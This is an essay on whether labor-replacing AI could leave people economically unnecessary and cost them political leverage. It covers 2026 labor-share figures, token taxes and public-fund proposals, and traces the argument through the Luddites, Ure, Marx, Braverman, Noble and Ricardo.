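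If the preference holds for some services, Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies to them, because no amount of computing power can replace the worker. Thompson and colleagues note that rich societies tend to spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. The labor share might therefore settle well above zero. These workers would have income to tax, but they would have little leverage over a state that could get its revenue elsewhere, because a government can survive a strike by musicians much longer than one by power station workers.

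Firms may also keep people because machines cost too much. A 2024 study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, human labor would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs in other parts of AI have fallen far faster. Dave Friedman, a commentator quoted in Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), says that the price per token, the unit of text AI companies use to measure usage, has fallen about 200-fold a year.

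Labor as a whole could lose most of its leverage while workers in the few remaining bottlenecks, perhaps some electricians or chip engineers, had more than ever. Restrepo expects workers whose tasks AI can't yet do to earn large premiums until AI automates the last of those tasks.

### Work and pay in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress, but the index only includes projects that a freelancer can finish at a computer and send to the client. It leaves out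 nursing, plumbing and most of what a manager does, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all work.

The labor share has also fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production. *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (Hindustan Times) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees get less than half. The share was 51.4% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026), and 58% in 1980.

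Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% measures something slightly different, because it comes from an international database that counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for work. The 49.6% covers only employees, so it leaves out a self-employed plumber's earnings. It also leaves out the profits that many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive, although these are partly a reward for work. ITIF, a technology think tank, points out that gross domestic income also includes the rent that homeowners would notionally pay themselves. This notional rent lowers the labor share without any employer gaining from it.

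The decline is still real. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure allows for the self-employed and excludes government and owner-occupied housing. It put the labor share of business output at 52.8% in the second quarter. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that this was the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

AI's part in this is unclear. The labor share began to fall in the 1970s, and economists have blamed computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the recent decline largely predate AI. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota thinks AI could already be contributing, because it can do some of the work of highly paid employees, who may then have to accept lower salaries.

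AI could also reduce the labor share without replacing any workers. Technology companies that employ relatively few people are making large profits from the AI boom. Alphabet made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. The labor share's fall from 51.4% to 49.6% is therefore weak evidence that employers need people less.

### How far a state could do without people

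As wages become a smaller part of the economy, a government can raise less by taxing them. Irwin, Wu and Barez reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes could raise, as a share of GDP: *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1, the limit is about 38% of GDP at a labor share of 60%, but about 9% at a labor share of 10%. A government in that position would have to find other revenue whether or not it wanted to be independent of its citizens.

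Officials are probably the easiest state employees to replace, because much of their work is reading forms, applying rules and writing letters. Soldiers and police are harder to replace. In Ukraine, drones have done much of the killing, but both armies have needed infantry to hold ground and crews to launch, repair and supply the drones. Cameras and software can identify people in a crowd, but officers still have to make the arrests. Restrepo lists national security and policing among the likely bottlenecks, so by his reasoning computers and robots would eventually do this work. He thinks the work of judges may be supplementary, so people might keep doing it.

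A ruler could escape most of his dependence on citizens long before machines did all of this work. If he needs 5,000 technicians instead of 500,000 conscripts, he can choose them for their loyalty and pay them very well. They would also have much less in common with the rest of the population than conscripts do.

### Who would buy the goods?

Drago and Laine argue that if people lost their wages, companies could sell to states, other companies and rich individuals instead. Owners therefore might not need to keep paying everyone just to have customers. This fits basic accounting, because everything an economy sells becomes somebody's income. If workers receive less, owners receive more and can spend it on mansions, weapons or data centers.

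Some of this shift is already visible. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI were running at $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. The buyers are mostly companies, not households, but they hope to use the machines to sell services later, and many of the eventual customers will be people with wages. The boom shows that businesses can provide a great deal of demand for a while, but not that they could do so indefinitely.

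A sudden loss of wages could also cause a slump before owners found new uses for their money. Companies as a group might then support payments to the public. An individual company would still have no reason to keep unnecessary staff, because those workers would spend only a tiny part of their wages on its products. Consumers would therefore have leverage only if companies acted together, and they would lose it once other buyers replaced them.

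### Votes

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some investors expect politics to limit how far labor's share of income can fall. Jason Draho of the bank UBS told the Wall Street Journal that politics would "start to push back" if that share kept falling sharply.

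The data center votes also show a kind of leverage that doesn't depend on work. AI companies need land, water and electricity, and local voters can refuse them permission to build. Opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water use and pollution, and people can have those grievances and act on them without being economically useful.

This leverage is limited because a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, and a state or national government that wants the revenue can overrule local voters. The voters of 2026 were still workers and taxpayers, so their success can't show how governments would treat voters they didn't need. Kuwait's experience suggests that such voters can keep their influence for decades and then lose it quickly.

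### Ownership

People who own shares in AI companies would receive income without working. Millions of Americans already own some through their retirement accounts, and a government can invest on everyone's behalf, as Norway's does. If returns on capital rise as wages fall, even a modest holding could become worth a lot. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

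Most people own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly 90% of household-owned shares. A family that loses its wages and has to sell its shares to pay the rent will miss the later gains. Small shareholders also have almost no control over a company and depend on courts and governments to enforce their claims.

Shareholders could lose control even while they kept their income. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new type of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. The AI managers could sign contracts and spend the company's money. The ownership requirement would help courts find a human owner when something went wrong, and it would ensure that the profits still went to people. But such companies would also normalize the separation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people own the economy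 and machines make its decisions.

### Law

Courts already protect people who produce nothing, such as infants and people too ill to work. Rich people have good reason to keep the courts strong, because they rely on them to protect their property from rivals and the government. Abolishing everyone else's rights might put their own at risk.

But the powerful can reduce other people's legal rights without giving up their own. A legislature can cut benefits or restrict citizenship and leave shareholders' rights alone. The Gulf states have long enforced commercial contracts while denying foreign workers political rights.

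A law can also give people a say in companies that no longer employ them. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the Democratic congresswoman's plan to require AI companies to hold a public charter to operate, with reapproval every 10 years. Each company would have a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board. The plan is not yet a bill. If Congress passed it, the public could demand more at each renewal, but a government that no longer needed the public could use the renewals to weaken the charter's conditions.

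### Protest

People without jobs can still disrupt a city by protesting, and they have plenty of time to do it. They could also block roads to data centers or surround government buildings. None of this depends on the value of their work, and neither does revolt in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

An essay in The New Republic explains why people displaced by AI may find it hard to organize. Steelworkers shared a workplace, a craft and an employer, and they could see they had the same problem. Programmers, paralegals and consultants often don't think of themselves as labor until they lose their jobs, and by then they are scattered. When companies stop hiring beginners, these professions also lose the new members they need to continue.

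The essay may underrate ways of organizing outside the workplace. Retired people have no workplace, but American pensioners became a powerful political group partly because they had a benefit to defend. A widespread payment to people without work could have the same effect. The greater danger to protest is probably the automated surveillance and armed drones that Drago and Laine expect.

### Taxing tokens and sharing ownership

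Several politicians and researchers want to secure the public's claim on AI income while voters still have leverage. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists options from taxes on data centers to public ownership, and warns that job losses would shrink the existing tax base. One of the most popular ideas is a token tax, which Irwin, Wu and Barez define as a surcharge on the use of an AI model at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The firm that supplies the computing power would check how many tokens the AI company had processed and report the tax due.

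They say governments should pass such a tax before they lose all incentive to. Others want it ready for a crisis. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment.

Friedman objects that a token is only an accounting unit, that companies could redesign their systems to count fewer tokens, and that falling prices would soon make any fixed charge either crushing or trivial. These are good arguments against a fixed tax per token, but a tax on a percentage of the customer's bill largely avoids them. He also argues that taxing domestic providers would favor foreign ones. Irwin, Wu and Barez try to avoid this by taxing AI where customers use it, wherever the model runs.

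Their own version of the token tax exempts AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its whole staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that AI, so the tax would miss much of the use that destroys jobs.

The right tax also depends on who owns the AI. Wossnig simulated one economy that owns its AI and another that pays foreign owners for it. In the importing economy, token, robot and corporate taxes largely missed the money going abroad. Only taxes collected at the source, such as a levy on AI companies' local sales, reached it. In the simulations, wealth taxes greatly reduced wealth inequality, while an income tax that funded a universal basic income hardly changed it. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the point about basic income is sound, because people who spend their payments each month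 don't come to own the machines.

The essay in The New Republic therefore argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaces them. Under a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), large AI companies would have to give half of their stock to a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders thinks the stock could be worth $7 trillion. The fund would then pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per person a year, not a month as the headline states. Reason argues that the bill would probably lower the companies' value, which would reduce the payments. But the fund would also vote its shares and appoint directors, so the public would gain some control as well as income.

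A later government could repeal any of these measures. Alaska's experience suggests that a payment to everybody would be hard to abolish but easier to cut. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans still get their dividend, but the legislature and the governor now have to agree on its size.

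## Machines that weaken workers' bargaining power: the older labor critique

People were already worrying two centuries ago that machines would weaken their bargaining position. Most of these earlier critics feared a smaller loss than the one the argument about AI describes, and the difference is in what employers still need from people once the machines are running.

| | What machines do to workers | What employers still need from people |
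|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Take over a particular job | Work in other jobs |
| Deskilling | Let someone with little training do a skilled job | Somebody to do the job, though almost anybody will do |
| Reserve army | Add to the unemployed, who compete for the remaining jobs | The work of the employed, and the unemployed to hold wages down |
| Economically unnecessary | Do nearly everything more cheaply | Little or nothing |

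The last two rows are easy to confuse because people are out of work in both. Herman Merivale, a nineteenth-century Oxford economist whom Karl Marx quotes in *Capital* (1867), suggested a way to tell them apart by considering what would happen if the unemployed left. He thought that if Britain sent several hundred thousand surplus workers abroad during a slump, manufacturers would be short of labor as soon as trade revived. In 1863, after the American Civil War had cut off Lancashire's cotton and put much of the county out of work, Edmund Potter, a former president of the Manchester Chamber of Commerce, opposed helping the unemployed to emigrate because the mills would need them again. He would not have had that reason to object if the workers had been economically unnecessary.

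### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, considers it a mistake to use their name to mean hatred of technology, as people now do. In Nottinghamshire, stocking makers objected to wide knitting frames, which employers used to make cheap cloth that was cut up and sewn into poor-quality stockings. They also objected to "colts," workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

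On January 1, 1812, the knitters issued a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office" in Sherwood Forest (reprinted in *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*). They threatened to destroy frames that made "spurious articles" and frames whose owners paid less than the agreed rates, but not ordinary frames that made good stockings at the proper price.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, calls this "collective bargaining by riot" and explains why it made sense. The knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so it was hard to stop a hungry neighbor from taking a striker's place. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham noted that one firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because most of its knitters owned their frames. Most other firms rented frames out, which gave them control over the workers, and he thought breaking the frames might be the most effective way to put pressure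 on those firms. The knitters used vandalism largely to make withdrawing their labor effective, though it isn't purely economic leverage, since it can also hurt an owner who needs no workers.

The croppers of Yorkshire had more reason to fear the machines themselves. They trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and the new shearing frames let less skilled people do the work. The frames both deskilled the work and displaced croppers, which threatened the whole trade. But the mills still needed people to run the frames. Griffin concludes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that English machine-breakers between 1811 and 1830 mostly challenged the effects of machinery on labor rather than innovation itself.

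The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. Binfield attributes the end of the movement partly to soldiers and spies, and partly to cheaper food, the lifting of trade restrictions and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. The Luddites may therefore have gained something from their protests, though their influence is hard to separate from the effect of improving trade.

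### Andrew Ure and the Iron Man

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the factory districts in 1834, welcomed what the croppers had feared. His book, published the next year, described how mill owners dealt with the mule spinners, well-paid men who ran the machines that spun cotton yarn. After a series of strikes around Hyde and Stalybridge, several owners asked a Manchester machine-making firm to have its partner Richard Roberts design a mule that needed no skilled spinner. By the end of 1834, more than sixty mills were using his machine, which the workers called the Iron Man. Ure concluded that once owners of capital could use science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility."

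Ure also wrote that every improvement in machinery tends either to replace human labor altogether or to make it cheaper, by substituting women and children for men or ordinary laborers for craftsmen. Essays on labor-replacing AI describe the first effect, but Ure's examples illustrate the second. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25 shillings each. In another Stockport mill, six youths and two boys ran six of the new machines. Its owner did not need skilled men, but he still needed these eight young workers.

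Ure was too confident in the Iron Man. Employers had commissioned the machine to break strikes, but it did not end the spinners' leverage. The historian William Lazonick showed in 1979 that adult men went on running these self-acting mules in Lancashire for generations. They recruited and supervised their own assistants, which suited the owners, and their union became one of the strongest in Britain.

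### Marx on strikes and the unemployed

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx mocked Ure but agreed with him about the purpose of the machines. He called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes" and thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely for that purpose. He cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who introduced self-acting tools after long strikes by engineers in 1851. Nasmyth told a commission on trade unions that he had cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750.

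He also said that his profits had risen considerably, which makes "sole purpose" hard to accept. An employer who can halve the number of men he pays has good reason to buy the tools even without a strike. The strikes may mainly have affected how soon he bought them.

Marx sometimes seems to describe people who have become economically unnecessary. When a machine takes over a worker's tool, he writes, the worker becomes unsaleable, like banknotes that are no longer legal tender. But he adds that some of these workers are ruined trying to compete with the machine, as the English hand-loom weavers were over several decades, while others crowd into whatever trades will take them and drive down wages there.

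They therefore become part of the reserve army, and *Capital* explains why employers benefit from having one. In slack times the unemployed push wages down, and in booms they limit what employed workers can demand. They also let a growing industry hire thousands of people at once without taking them from other industries. Marx cites English farm wages in the 1850s, which rose when war and railway building drew laborers away, in Wiltshire from 7 to 8 shillings a week. According to Marx, the farmers responded by bringing in more machinery and soon had as many spare laborers as they wanted.

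In Marx's account, people who are too old, ill or badly injured to work do come close to being economically unnecessary. He calls such paupers the "dead weight" of the reserve army, and says capitalists mostly leave workers and the lower middle class to pay for them. But they were a small part of the population, and he didn't expect everybody else to join them.

He thought that machines could throw people out of work while factories employed more people than ever. In his example, a business spends £500 a week, including £300 on wages for 300 workers. Machinery then cuts the share spent on wages from three fifths to one fifth, so the same £500 employs only 100. If the business grows until it spends £2,000 a week, it will employ 400.

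In this example, the change also triples the spending that each striker would idle if the whole workforce stopped, a consequence Marx does not work out. Each worker kept about £1.67 of weekly spending in productive use before the change and keeps £5 in use afterward. The owner is better protected against any one worker, whom he can replace from the reserve army, but more exposed if all the workers stop and nobody takes their place.

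Marx described machines as a weapon against workers but still expected workers to win, partly because he foresaw a working class "always increasing in numbers" that the factory would discipline, unite and organize. He also expected trade unions to bring the employed and the unemployed together so that they would stop undercutting each other. Both hopes assume that employers will keep needing many workers, although in notes he left unpublished Marx also considered production that was almost fully automatic.

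### Braverman on deskilling

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, updated this analysis in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that modern management separates the planning of work from its execution. Managers study how skilled workers do a job, move the knowledge into an office and send back detailed instructions. Machines then make the instructions easier to enforce.

In 1832, Charles Babbage described how a firm can save money by dividing a job according to the skill each part requires. Suppose a craftsman earns $40 an hour and spends two hours of an eight-hour day on the difficult parts of his job. He costs $320 a day. If the firm pays him only for those two hours and hires someone at $20 an hour for the other six, the same work costs $200. The firm also depends less on its workers, because it can train a replacement for the easier part in a few days.

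Braverman found the same process in offices, where clerks had become much more numerous and much easier to replace. In his account, workers displaced by machinery formed a reserve army that supplied the growing clerical and service trades with cheap labor, so he didn't think employers were running out of uses for people.

Critics soon objected that deskilling was only one strategy available to managers. Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that firms often give skilled workers considerable freedom because they gain more from workers' willing cooperation than from close control. Many of the fastest-growing occupations of the twentieth century also required more schooling. Braverman's account is therefore better as a description of what happened to particular jobs than as a general law about work.

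Deskilling does not always weaken workers as a group. Most production jobs at General Motors in the 1930s took little training, so the company could have replaced almost any one of its assembly workers. But strikers occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days in the winter of 1936 to 1937 and kept replacements away from the machines. The company gave in and recognized their union. The occupation served much the same purpose as frame-breaking had for the Nottinghamshire knitters, though it did less damage to the equipment.

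Braverman deliberately left workers' organizations and political views out of the book, which can make it read like a story of steady defeat. He didn't mean it that way, and in a later reply to commentators he said he had every confidence in the revolutionary potential of the working class.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

If managers want control as well as low costs, their choices between machines should reflect that. David Noble, a historian of technology, thought he had found an example in the machine tools that cut metal parts. Machinists traditionally guided these tools by hand with cranks and levers. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) compares two methods that engineers developed after the Second World War to automate them.

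General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the tool's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced identical copies.

The other method, numerical control, began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning union leaders about automation that same year. A programmer turned the drawing of a part into a mathematical description of the tool's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so nobody had to make the part by hand first.

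Both methods reduced the labor needed for each copy, but they affected workers' leverage differently. With record-playback, a firm needed a skilled machinist whenever it wanted to make something new. With numerical control, it could have the instructions written in an office and, in theory, hire someone less skilled to watch the machine.

Noble shows that numerical control prevailed with Air Force backing, not because it was cheaper. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 it agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. Machine builders competed to meet military specifications and had little reason to worry about cost. Some aircraft plants resisted the standard programming language because it was so cumbersome, until senior managers, who wanted Air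 Force contracts, insisted on it.

This shows that the state created the market, but not that anybody wanted to weaken machinists. For evidence of that intent, Noble relied heavily on interviews. Engineers and managers told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of speed and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. General Electric's managers had reason to care about this because the company had been through a major strike in 1946. Noble also described an arms factory at Kongsberg in Norway, where machinists routinely corrected the programs themselves. American managers often forbade this, though the equipment did not require them to.

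There is also a plausible technical explanation. The Air Force wanted wing sections and engine parts with complicated curves, which required a tool to move along as many as five axes at once. A machinist could hardly record such a movement without being able to perform it. Record-playback had other technical weaknesses, and it never received anything close to the funding that might have fixed them. Noble's *Forces of Production*, the 1984 book that grew out of this research, also has a gap in its evidence, because somebody had destroyed important Air Force records before he began.

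Kuttner and James Fallows raised a different objection in the New York Review of Books. Kuttner, who ran a company selling computer systems to toolmakers, wrote that the big aerospace plants had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that in small workshops the technology made workers more skilled. His business gave him a commercial interest in the technology, but also knowledge of the workshops. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but doubted its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

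Noble's evidence shows that some managers valued control for its own sake and saw this as a reason against record-playback, but it does not establish that record-playback would have succeeded if they had felt differently.

### What the threat alone does to wages

The threat of automation may hold down pay even if an employer never buys a machine. The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built a model of the American labor market in which a firm with a vacancy can keep looking for a worker or automate the job. This option makes the firm less desperate to hire, so the worker it does find has to accept lower pay. The threat is strongest in a boom, when workers would otherwise be able to ask for more. Leduc and Liu estimated the model on American data and concluded that the threat helps explain why wages move so little when unemployment moves a lot. But other things can also keep wages steady,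 and the model's fit to the data does not rule them out.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated a related effect from automation that had actually taken place. Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, for instance because they have a strong union. A firm saves most by automating their jobs, and when it does, the workers lose this premium. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and compared groups that had been more and less exposed to automation between 1980 and 2016. They attributed 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation. Lost premiums accounted for about a fifth of that, or roughly a tenth of the whole rise. The pattern is similar to what happened to Ure's mule spinners, but in these data the loss of bargaining power matters much less than the fall in demand for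 people's work.

### A strike five years before the machines

Weakened leverage is harder to distinguish from lost leverage when workers are still essential but everyone can foresee their replacement. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year before wages, pays its workers 40, and earns nothing if they strike. In five years, it will be able to rent machines that do all their work for 50 a year.

If the workers strike today for 55, they still have a great deal of leverage. The firm can't wait five years without income, so it may well agree. But it will switch to machines as soon as they arrive unless the workers then accept 50 or less. The machines limit future pay to 50, but workers who cost less than that are still useful to the firm. If they left for good after five years, the firm would lose 10 a year, because it would have to pay 50 for work that had cost it 40.

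If the machines cost only 5 a year, the firm will never again pay more than 5 for the same work. That is too little for anyone to live on, so these workers will be economically unnecessary to the firm. What other firms can automate determines whether the workers are unnecessary to employers in general or only displaced.

American dockworkers have been in roughly this position. When those on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, ports elsewhere were already using automated cranes and vehicles. The strike lasted three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years, followed by contract limits on automation. West Coast dockworkers had made a different bargain in 1960, when they let employers introduce new machinery in return for $29 million paid into a fund for pensions and guaranteed earnings. Both groups used the leverage they still had to protect themselves against losing it,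 which they could not have done once the machines were in place.

### Author by author

None of these writers describes people in general as economically unnecessary to firms, let alone to states. The government that hunted the Luddites was fighting Napoleon and badly needed soldiers and taxes, but the knitters' complaint was with their employers. None of the writers cites rentier states as evidence either. They differ on the other three of the six elements, and on what they expected to happen to workers' collective power.

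| | Political standing depends on being needed | Ordinary incentives suffice | The loss is permanent | Workers' collective power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | No | No, they blamed dishonest employers | No | Could survive if employers kept to the old rules |
| Ure | No | Partly, but owners also ordered machines to break strikes | Yes, for unruly craftsmen | Would shrink |
| Marx in *Capital* | Partly | Yes | No | Would grow until it overthrew capitalism |
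| Braverman | No | Yes | No | Would grow, as he said outside the book |
| Noble | No | Partly, since managers also wanted control | No | Seemed to be growing, then collapsed |

Marx comes closest to linking political power with being needed, because he expected workers to get their strength from the factories that brought them together. But he was explaining how workers could take power, while the argument about AI is about why rulers grant people rights. His conclusion was also much more hopeful, and it depends on factories employing large numbers of workers.

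Noble's work is the hardest to reconcile with the current argument's claim that ordinary incentives are enough. If managers sometimes choose a machine because it gives them control, they may automate before it is profitable. They could also choose differently if workers had more say, which was the point of his book. He began it in the mid-1970s, when he thought a lively labor movement was about to win workers that say.

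In a new preface in 2010, he recalled that this promise had "utterly vanished" by the time he finished. He blamed a recession and the political strength of corporations, at a time when firms were also rushing to computerize. American factories still employed more than 17 million people in 1984, so their workers had lost much of their power even though employers still needed them.

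## Production without workers in Ricardo, Sismondi and Marx

Nearly all the critics who wrote about workshops and strikes assumed that employers would go on needing labor. Some economists had already gone further and asked what a whole nation needs from its people. In 1817 David Ricardo, then the leading economist in Britain, argued that two million more inhabitants might not make a country any stronger. Two years later J. C. L. Simonde de Sismondi, an economist from Geneva, replied by imagining an England with a single inhabitant.

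### Ricardo's ten or twelve millions

Ricardo distinguished a country's gross revenue, everything it produces in a year, from its net revenue, what remains after subtracting what its laborers need to live and work. Marx quoted the main passages in *Theories of Surplus Value*. In one of them, a country produces goods worth £20 million and its laborers need £10 million to live, so its net revenue is £10 million. Landlords and capitalists get all of this as rent and profit if wages are exactly £10 million, but laborers get £4 million of it if wages are £14 million.

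Ricardo thought governments could draw taxes only from net revenue, meaning rent and profit. If a government taxed the bread of a laborer who earned only enough for necessaries, he argued, the laborer's wages would have to rise or he could not go on working, so his employer would end up bearing the tax. The money for fleets and armies therefore depended on rent and profit, however many people it took to produce them. A capitalist who makes £2,000 a year doesn't care whether he employs a hundred men or a thousand, and Ricardo suggested that the nation's real interest was similar. If rent and profit stayed the same, it was "of no importance" whether the nation had ten or twelve million inhabitants.

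The first two rows of the table use Ricardo's figures. The last two continue his reasoning.

| People producing food and clothing | People they can supply | Surplus after supplying themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 12 million | enough for 5 million |
| 5 million | 10 million | enough for 5 million |
| 1 million | 6 million | enough for 5 million |
| None | 5 million | enough for 5 million |

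By this reasoning, all four countries can support the same army and raise the same taxes. This comes close to implying that a state can have people it doesn't need even when everyone is working. But the country in the first row could not lose two million of its seven million producers without consequence. With the same methods, the other five million would supply about 8.6 million people, and the surplus would shrink from enough for 5 million to enough for 3.6 million. The two million become unnecessary only when better methods let five million do the work of seven. They would then lose their leverage over the government as well as over their employers.

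The state would still need people to serve as soldiers and sailors, because net revenue pays for them but does not replace them. Even the country in the last row has a use for five million people, as long as the government wants men to fight and the rich want servants. Ricardo's argument shows at most that a state could do without many people's taxes while still relying on other people's service.

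Ricardo weakened the claim in a footnote, conceding that he might have put it too strongly. Laborers generally earn somewhat more than bare necessities, he wrote, and the difference may enable them to contribute to the country's defense. This exception is much larger now, because most employees in rich countries earn far more than they need to survive. In Ricardo's terms, they receive a large part of the net revenue, and governments tax it heavily. His indifference to population size would apply to them only if their wages fell to subsistence, as they might under labor-replacing AI.

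### A king with a crank

Sismondi replied in his *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819) that if Ricardo was right, the only thing left to wish for was that the king, living alone on the island, would keep turning a crank to make automatons do all the work of England.

Sismondi's remark takes Ricardo's view to an absurd conclusion. If the goal is net revenue, and people who produce only enough to support themselves add nothing to it, a country should want as few of them as possible, and a single king with a good enough machine would be ideal. Hardly anybody would want this, so something must be wrong with the goal. Sismondi had already proposed a different one in *Political Economy* (1815), where he defined the subject as the study of how the greatest number of people in a state can share in the highest degree of physical happiness, so far as that depends on government. An island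 with one man on it fails by that standard, however much his automatons produce.

Sismondi feared that the machines of his own time, not future automatons, would throw people out of work and leave manufacturers short of customers, though he didn't blame the machines themselves. *Functional socialism* quotes him as saying that the real calamity was the unjust distribution of the goods.

Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) recounts Sismondi's dispute with J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and disciple of Ricardo. McCulloch held that every new supply of goods is also a demand for other goods, so there could be no general glut. Sismondi asked who would buy the goods. In McCulloch's example, each employer had a hundred workers. Sismondi calculated that if machines multiplied output a hundredfold and wages did not rise, each employer would have to consume enough to support 10,000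 workers. He thought a rich man might manage that in lace and ribbons, but not in wine, sugar and spices.

Luxemburg thought Sismondi had abandoned his best question, which was who would buy the goods if capitalists saved their profits to expand production instead of spending them on luxuries. Drago and Laine would reply that the powerful can always find uses for more output, as a king with automatons could presumably have them build a navy.

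Sismondi's image also leaves out the people the argument about AI is mainly about. His king has no subjects left, so he never has to decide whether to feed them, ignore them or drive them off the land. In Drago and Laine's scenario, the people are still there after machines have taken over all the work.

### Ricardo's example of the machine

Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited everybody, apart from the trouble of moving workers and capital from one trade to another. He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He explained that he had wrongly assumed a society's gross income would rise whenever its net income did.

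In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessaries has £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000 of it, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000. The next year, he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after spending his usual £2,000 on himself, he has only £5,500 left for wages.

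The numbers of workers in the table assume a wage of £25 a year, which is not in Ricardo.

| | Before | While building the machine | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Workers | 520 | 520 | 220 |

Ricardo asked what difference it made to the capitalist whether his gross income was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, since his profit was the same in each case. It matters a great deal to the 300 workers who have lost their jobs, because the gross produce that has to support them has halved. Ricardo concluded that the laborers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error."

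The capitalist still needs the other 220. Senior makes this easier to see in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) by counting men instead of pounds. A capitalist hires 26 men, of whom 20 produce the wages for all 26 and six make things for his own use. He then has ten men build a machine that lets seven men produce wages for 13. He can now hire seven men to run the machine and six to make things for him, so he lives as well as before with half the workforce. He would live much worse if those 13 left too.

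Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, offer an explanation for why Ricardo's capitalist builds a machine that earns him nothing extra. In their reconstruction, the machine raises output on one quality of land, and the capitalist builds it because he expects to keep the gain. Once it is in use, rents rise and the landlords take the gain instead. Whether workers as a whole lose then depends on how the landlords use the gain. If it exceeds £8,250 a year and they spend it on goods that workers make without machinery, total employment ends up higher than before.

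Ricardo qualified his argument in similar ways. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions came gradually and mostly affected how people invested new savings. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and their new capital would in time restore the earlier demand for labor. He also warned against discouraging machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Drago and Laine make a similar point about taxing AI companies.

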